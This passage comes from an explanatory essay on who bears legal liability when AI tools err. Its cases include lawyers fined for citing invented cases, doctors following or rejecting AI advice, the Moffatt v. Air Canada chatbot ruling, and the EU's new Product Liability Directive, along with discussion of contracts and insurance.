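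Honesty can reduce the penalty. A federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Using a specialist product is no excuse, since the database includes errors from tools sold to lawyers. Judges and arbitrators make these mistakes too. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which the state's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order over invented citations, and a Quebec case in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award for the same reason.

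It is hard to tell whether the penalties deter anyone. Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. That decline may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of about 712 at the end of December 2025, but the latest figures imply about 940 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 of them later. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models rather than fear of judges.

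The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that they now often involve false quotations or misstated law. Searching for the case name won't reveal those. Some lawyers also repeat the mistake after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another fake case, then cited one in the next sentence.

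The typical fine is small compared with the value of the time a lawyer saves by skipping checks over many briefs. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, skipping two hours of checks saves $600 per brief. A $3,000 fine outweighs that saving only if the chance of paying it is above 20%. Lawyers lose far more from suspension and bad publicity, so these probably deter them better than fines do.

### Doctors who follow a wrong tool or ignore a right one

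A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, but a doctor often can't check a diagnosis so easily. Medical negligence law therefore compares the doctor with a reasonably competent one in the same situation. Following a wrong AI recommendation isn't negligent in itself, and neither is ignoring a correct one. A doctor who accepts a recommended dose ten times the normal one without checking it is probably negligent. A doctor who accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis that most colleagues would also have accepted probably isn't, and the patient then has to seek compensation from the hospital or the tool's provider.

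The standard of care also changes as practice changes. If nearly nine in ten alerts were false, as with Epic's first sepsis model, few courts would blame a nurse for doubting one. If a later tool became reliable and most hospitals used it, ignoring its alerts without a reason would be harder to defend.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) point out in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that this standard favours conventional treatment. If a tool correctly recommends an unusual treatment and the doctor gives the usual one, the doctor has met the normal standard even though the patient does worse. If the doctor follows an unusual recommendation that turns out to be wrong, the departure from normal care counts against them. Doctors who worry about lawsuits would therefore use tools mainly to confirm what they already planned to do, and would benefit little when the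 tool's recommendation is better than their own plan.

Jurors may be more sympathetic to doctors who follow AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual care, and so giving standard care, brought no similar benefit.

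Ignoring an AI tool looks bad in hindsight if the tool was right. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73% did when an AI had detected the bleed. When participants also learned how often the AI's alerts were false, the figure fell to 49%. So a hospital that records its tool's false alert rate could help its doctors in court. The participants only read short scenarios online, though, while real jurors hear experts and discuss the case.

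### Deployers and the Air Canada chatbot

An employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence, so a hospital often pays the compensation for a doctor's mistake. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance if it installs a sepsis model without testing the cut-off on its own patients. When an organisation gives wrong information directly to the public, the claim is usually for negligent misstatement, also called negligent misrepresentation.

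The best-known AI example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

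Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares.

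Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called its analysis rather superficial. The decision also says little about disclaimers, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. It is therefore unknown whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline from liability.

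Older English cases suggest that responsibility depends on who the parties are. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a bank was not liable for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference to another business "without responsibility". In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, who had little practical choice but to trust the survey. A small-print disclaimer under a chatbot's answer may well fail for the same reason, especially if the organisation encourages people to use the chatbot instead of telephoning.

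*Moffatt* is harder to apply to a tool that only staff see. The disability claimant never read the two-page summary, so never relied on it. English courts have dealt with a similar problem in job references, which one employer writes and another reads. In *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer owed a duty of care to the person the reference was about. But courts are reluctant to award damages against public authorities for wrong decisions, and a benefit claimant would normally appeal instead.

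### Why the law treats information differently from products

Someone burned by a faulty kettle can usually sue the manufacturer without proving it was careless. Courts have mostly refused to extend this rule to published information. An author can't know how many people will read a sentence or what they will do with it, so liability could be almost unlimited. Publishers might also avoid useful subjects for fear of being sued. And readers can normally judge advice before they act on it.

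American courts made an exception for aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court considered a Las Vegas landing chart that a crew had used before a fatal crash. Its figures were correct, but two diagrams of the approach appeared to use the same scale but didn't. The court treated the chart as a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld strict liability for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure from the government. The publisher, Jeppesen, had turned the procedure into a product of its own, so the government's error didn't excuse it.

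That court reached the opposite result for a book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The judges held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. They compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use mechanically, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

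The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case, *Krone* (C-65/20), in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the printed newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the paper as a physical object.

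By these comparisons, an overpayment score is more like a chart, and a general answer about country conditions is more like a book. But the distinction is weaker for an AI tool than for an encyclopedia, because the tool selects information for a particular case and is often meant to reduce how much its user has to read.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product subject to strict liability, whether people install it or use it online. It does not treat information as a product, and its preamble excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. The rules apply to products first marketed after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone modifies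 them substantially.

The change needs national laws, and not every country is ready. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the change was due, Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so the provider of an information tool can't protect itself just by telling doctors to check everything. Foreseeable use includes some careless use, such as mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. The provider also remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software or updates it controls.

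The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, the provider must disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for example because the injured person would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions.

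The largest gap in the Directive is that people cannot claim for purely financial loss or discrimination. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. A claimant who wrongly loses a disability benefit therefore gets nothing under the Directive for the missing payments. They may have a claim under the GDPR if a breach of its rules, such as the duty to keep data accurate, caused them harm. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

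### A wrong calculation and an old guideline

Suppose a drug's dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The hospital's record correctly gives a patient's weight as 154 pounds (70 kg), but a new dosage tool reads the number as kilograms. It recommends 770 mg instead of 350 mg, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient's kidneys fail.

The new rules apply fairly clearly to this case, because the fault is in the software and caused a physical injury. The doctor's failure to notice the fault doesn't reduce what the provider owes the patient, because under the Directive, a third party's acts or omissions don't reduce liability. The doctor may also be liable if a competent colleague would have questioned the dose.

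Suppose another tool does no calculation. It quotes a guideline that allows up to 400 mg a day, although a newer version has lowered the limit to 200 mg. Whether the patient can use the Directive probably depends on how the tool came to show the old limit.

| What went wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The medical society hadn't yet published the new limit online, and the tool quoted its website correctly | Wrong information, so no strict liability |
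| The tool had both versions, and its search picked the old one | Probably defective software |
| The provider never loaded the new version | Unclear |
| The tool had the new version, but the language model misstated it | Probably defective software |

In the unclear case, the provider could argue that its software worked perfectly and that the content was merely out of date, as in an old e-book. The patient could answer that people buy such a tool to get current guidelines. The Directive partly supports the patient, because it treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product. A feed of medical guidelines looks similar, if the provider controls it and the tool can't do its job without it. The provider could also dispute the last case, because a false statement still caused the harm. The patient's argument seems stronger in both cases, but a court will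 have to settle them.

### The supplier of the data

The injured person may never have heard of whoever made the original error, such as the payroll company that put a namesake's wages in the claimant's file. Credit reporting agencies have special duties of accuracy, but most data suppliers owe much less to people they have no contract with. One answer, from *Brocklesby*, is to let the injured person sue the company that turned the data into a product and leave that company to recover the money from its source.

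A tool can also create a false statement from accurate data. In September 2026, a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading AI answers that linked a German doctor to a serious criminal allegation. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) explains that the facts were true but were about a different man. Suing the sources would not have helped, because Google's system created the error when it combined them.

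### Does a human decision put the blame in the wrong place?

Critics argue that keeping a person in charge protects everyone else from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. On this view, a doctor, for example, takes the blame for a system whose workings only its provider could examine.

How fair it is to hold the doctor responsible depends on the error. Suppose a dosage tool makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 prescriptions. A doctor who writes 4,400 prescriptions a year would encounter one about every two years and might not recognise it. If 5,000 such doctors use the tool, there are 2,200 mistakes a year, or about six a day. The provider could find the pattern quickly if it collected reports, and one correction would protect every patient. Making each doctor pay gives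 the provider little incentive to do this. Omissions from a summary raise much the same problem.

The argument is much weaker for invented citations. A lawyer can check whether a case exists faster than a client or judge can, and knows which citations the legal argument depends on. Similarly, the caseworker is best placed to notice that a pay record has the wrong date of birth. If providers alone paid for such errors, professionals would have less reason to check for them.

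There are other good reasons to keep professionals responsible. A patient or client knows who the professional is and can complain to their regulator, which is much easier than tracing a fault through several software companies. Professionals also decide whether to use a tool and can stop using it when it seems unreliable.

More than one party can be responsible for the same error. If an AI tool recommends an absurd dose and a doctor accepts it, a court can hold both the doctor and the tool's provider liable. Holding the doctor liable is unfair when the law expects doctors to catch errors that competent doctors usually miss, or when the doctor is the only party the patient can realistically sue. The new Directive reduces the second problem for physical injuries, but it changes very little for decisions about benefits, loans and jobs, where the harm is mostly financial.

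### How contracts and insurance divide the loss

Organisations usually agree in advance who will pay for errors. A software contract may promise little about accuracy and cap the provider's liability at a year's fees. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay a patient €500,000 for negligence, and the contract caps the provider's liability to the hospital at €60,000. The hospital or its insurer pays the other €440,000, even if the fault was entirely in the software.

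The result can change if the patient sues the provider under the Directive. The cap doesn't bind the patient, because the Directive forbids contract terms that limit what an injured person can claim. The provider would owe the full amount and could then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover the cost from that firm, but the patient can still claim from both.

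The contract matters more for financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Although an agent that acts by itself isn't an information tool, a provider of financial analysis could use a similar clause, and a small customer would have little power to refuse it.

Insurance pays for many of these losses, but different policies cover different parties. A doctor's malpractice policy covers the doctor's negligence, while the AI provider needs cover for defective products. A lawyer's policy may pay a client who lost a case because of a fake citation, but not the court's fine. Gaps are also appearing. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer should check both its own policy and the provider's,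 since a start-up without insurance may be unable to pay for errors it has promised to cover.
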